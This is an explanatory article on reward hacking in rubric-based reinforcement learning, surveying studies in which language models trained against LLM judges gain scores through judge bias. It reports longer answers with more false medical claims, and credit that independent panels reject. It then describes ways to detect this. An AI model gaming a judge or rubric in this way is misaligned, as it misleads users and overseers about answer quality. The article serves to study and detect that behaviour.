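The trained model has to solve new problems without seeing the answer, so reasoning that merely justifies a known answer may teach it bad habits. A common remedy is to tell the writer of the reasoning not to reveal the answer early. Peng and colleagues' method starts with an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and checking, then fills in the details.

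| Training of Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard 2.0 | EQ-Bench 3 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary backward reasoning | 50.8 | 76.4 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| With strong instructions to hide the answer | 52.8 | 78.3 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| With an outline first | 59.5 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The outline method beats the other two on all four tests, but compares less favourably with the model before training. After training, the model answered only three fewer GPQA Diamond questions correctly, which could easily be noise, but its AIME score fell by 26 points, or almost eight of the 30 problems. The larger Qwen3-32B gained a point on GPQA Diamond and lost 14 on AIME. GPQA Diamond can therefore miss a serious loss in mathematical reasoning, so a mathematics test is a useful addition to the six.

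Peng and colleagues give judged scores only for the trained models, so their results don't show whether training improved scores on Arena-Hard or EQ-Bench 3. Arena-Hard also resembles the training data, because both use requests from Chatbot Arena.

The instructions to hide the answer raised the Arena-Hard and EQ-Bench 3 scores by about two points each, but lowered the score on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38.2 to 33.0. A researcher who ran only the six tests could easily have missed this drop.

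*ARES* turned web documents into about 102,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric, and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways. One model learned to imitate the reference answers, and the other received rewards for meeting the rubrics.

| Test | Scorer | Imitation | Rubric rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Judge | 35.8 | 41.5 | +5.7 |
| WritingBench | Judge | 37.1 | 38.2 | +1.2 |
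| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Answer key | 50.6 | 49.4 | −1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Answer key | 85.7 | 87.0 | +1.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Program | 46.4 | 54.9 | +8.5 |

The IFEval result is the most informative. A program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. The gain suggests that rubric rewards taught the model to do what the prompt asked. The HealthBench gain is consistent with that, but could also come from learning what judges reward. The MMLU-Pro score fell slightly, so there is no sign that rubric rewards added general knowledge.

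### When the training reward also comes from a judge

Methods such as RISE-RL and the one in *ARES* use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to write the ones that earn high rewards. For each prompt, it writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16. A judge marks them against a rubric, and the software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

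advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four responses get rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the last has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others have about −0.6 each. The training then pushes the model toward the last response, even if all four are equally good and the judge misread one criterion when scoring the last one.

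*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple model:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly cancels out over thousands of responses, but bias remains because it favours the same features every time. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the true quality. If quality rises by 1 point and bias by 6, the judge's score rises by 7. A test that uses the same judge will overstate the improvement in the same way.

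Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small model against a judge, and it outranked leading models on Arena-Hard without writing better.

### A weak judge's mistakes add up

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

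The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it played no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge credits ten new criteria of equal weight, and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

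| Training judge | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the medical model was learning earned credit that no panel member would have given. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

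The judges' most common mistake was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the response satisfied only one. For example, a response might tell a patient to avoid ibuprofen without explaining the risk to the kidneys, although the criterion asks for both. The judges also gave credit for claims that a response only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the exact point required. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger judge, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

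### A strong judge can't fix an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the medical model's responses from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, overall quality by 1.02 and conciseness by 2.91. The strong judge had mostly applied the rubric as written, and the rubric didn't penalise these losses enough.

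In these rubrics, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and under 9% went to criteria that check whether a statement is true or require the response to leave something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with 76% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on correctness or avoidance.

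A worse answer can therefore get a higher HealthBench score, even with an accurate judge. A pairwise comparison without a rubric could reveal this, but AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain too few health questions to do it well. A researcher can give a judge the two versions' responses to HealthBench conversations and ask which is better overall. The panel members are still language models and may share preferences that people don't have. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup with only one seed.

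### Longer answers with more false claims

Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, compared judge-based training with a method that needs no judge. In their method, a fixed copy of the original model is given the rubric, and the trained model learns to predict what that copy would write. By the end of training, the two Qwen-2.5 models in the study produced responses 1.6 to 2.3 times as long with judge-based training as with the other method.

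To find out what the extra text contained, the paper used a language model to extract the medical claims from the 7B model's responses to 300 HealthBench conversations and check each one.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | HealthBench score at the checkpoint that did best on the study's main medical test | Claims per response, end of training | Share of false claims, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
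| None | 23.5 | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| Rewards from a judge | 32.9 | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| No judge | 30.1 | 25.8 | 35.1% |

By these figures, judge-based training roughly doubled the number of true claims per response, from 11 to 21, and more than tripled the number of false ones, from about 5 to 17. On HealthBench alone, the judge-trained model would have ranked first. The exact shares are uncertain because the model that checked the claims can make mistakes, but it checked all three models' claims in the same way.

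Responses don't always get longer. Length changed much less for Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and their science responses became shorter with judge-based training. Researchers therefore have to measure length in each experiment instead of assuming it rose.

### Is a cheap training judge good enough?

Plesner and colleagues found less reason to worry about cheap judges. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges and used three leading models to score the results. On average, models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored within one point of those trained with the best judge tested. Using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cost even less, and those models came within three points on average but trailed by six on one set of HealthBench conversations.

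A judge's agreement with the leading models didn't reliably predict whether it would train the best model. Qwen3 8B scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the leading models more often. Training with a very weak judge left the smallest model well below its original score. So did letting Qwen3 8B grade its own responses, even though its agreement with the leading models was fairly high.

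This evidence is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Plesner and colleagues compared final rubric scores, which can't show whether the answers got worse in ways the rubrics leave out. A researcher can save money on the training judge if an independent judge evaluates the result.

### How to check for reward hacking

The evaluation judge should come from a different model family than both the training judge and the tested model. Guan and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen models with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and evaluated them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a benchmark's standard judge can accidentally break this rule. HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B, a popular training judge.

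Guan and colleagues also trained every model with three random seeds. Their method scored 45.1 on HealthBench, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between seeds, and the next best method scored 39.5. On WritingBench, it scored 67.6 against 66.0, and both methods varied by about 0.9. The HealthBench gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, but three runs are too few to establish the WritingBench gain.

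A second judge is most useful when it also grades earlier checkpoints. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench Hard. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

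A gap between two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, so its size doesn't prove reward hacking. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The second judge's errors could still change as the model's style changes, so the researchers also examined which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly credited and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

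As a remedy, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. With half the criteria left out, Claude's average late in training was 2 points higher on HealthBench Hard and 7 points higher on the science test. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method only slowed the decline.

These curves also show why the training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the reward was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

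If a panel is too expensive, the model's own probabilities can serve as a warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found each response with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap starts below zero and approaches zero as the model learns to write as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The measure can't detect what is missing from the rubric.

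Response length is the easiest check, but each judged test requires a separate average, because a model may write much longer health answers without writing longer stories.

Someone also has to read the responses. In a blind comparison, readers see the two versions' responses unlabeled and in random order. If they prefer the trained version on 32 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 77%, so even a small sample can be enough to detect a large improvement. Readers of health answers need medical training to spot confident false claims.

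A training method can also be tested in real use. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports an experiment on WeChat Search in which the trained model increased searches, time spent and positive user behaviour compared with the previous model. A judge's preferences can't directly produce these increases. But more time spent isn't always good, since longer answers also take longer to read.

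### A before-and-after table

In this invented example, a researcher trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing and health prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A DeepSeek model grades both versions on the five judged tests.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 41% | 43% | +2 |
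| AlpacaEval 2.0, average length | 1,600 characters | 2,500 characters | +56% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, style-controlled | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| WritingBench | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| EQ-Bench 3, rubric score | 71 | 74 | +3 |
| EQ-Bench 3, Elo score | 1000 | 1010 | +10 |
| HealthBench, raw | 40.0 | 47.0 | +7.0 |
| HealthBench, length-corrected | 40.6 | 41.6 | +1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 104 of 198 (52.5%) | 96 of 198 (48.5%) | −4.0 |

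**AlpacaEval.** The judge clearly prefers the new responses, but only two of the 14 points remain after correcting for length, which is within the noise. This suggests that users would get longer answers, with little reason to think they would be better.

**Arena-Hard.** The two-point gain is also within the noise. It is consistent with the corrected AlpacaEval score, but the two tests overlap too much for this to count as independent confirmation.

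A six-point gain on **WritingBench** would be substantial, since the test has 1,000 prompts, but the score has no length correction. The researcher therefore also asks the untrained model for longer texts and grades those. If they score 66, up from 62, asking for more text is enough to produce four of the six points.

**EQ-Bench 3.** A lead of ten Elo points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the two versions are practically tied. Responses are shortened for the Elo comparisons but not for rubric scoring, so extra length could explain the higher rubric score.

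**HealthBench.** Average length rose from 1,900 to 2,900 characters. The standard length correction adds 0.6 points to the old score and subtracts 5.4 from the new one, leaving a gain of one point. The uncorrected gain supports the narrower claim that the new answers cover more of what physicians listed. Checking individual claims would show whether the new answers also contain more errors.

**GPQA Diamond.** The model answered eight fewer questions correctly after training. If it lost 20 that it had previously got right and gained 12, the 95% interval for the change runs from −9.6 to +1.5 percentage points, so the fall may be due to chance. The fall is still worth investigating, because the training could have harmed the model's science ability and had no obvious way to improve it.

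The researcher first checks for responses without a readable answer letter, since the length limit may have cut some off. If every response has one, the researcher then collects several answers per question from both versions and adds a mathematics test.

Taken together, the rows best support the finding that the model writes more. A paper that reported only the raw AlpacaEval, WritingBench and HealthBench scores could present this training as a success on three tests, with gains of 14, 6 and 7 points. Readers who don't know which answers came from the newly trained model can help decide whether the extra text is worth having. If they prefer the longer answers and a fact-check finds no increase in errors, the corrections have probably removed a real benefit. If they prefer the old answers, the training mostly taught the model to satisfy rubrics.
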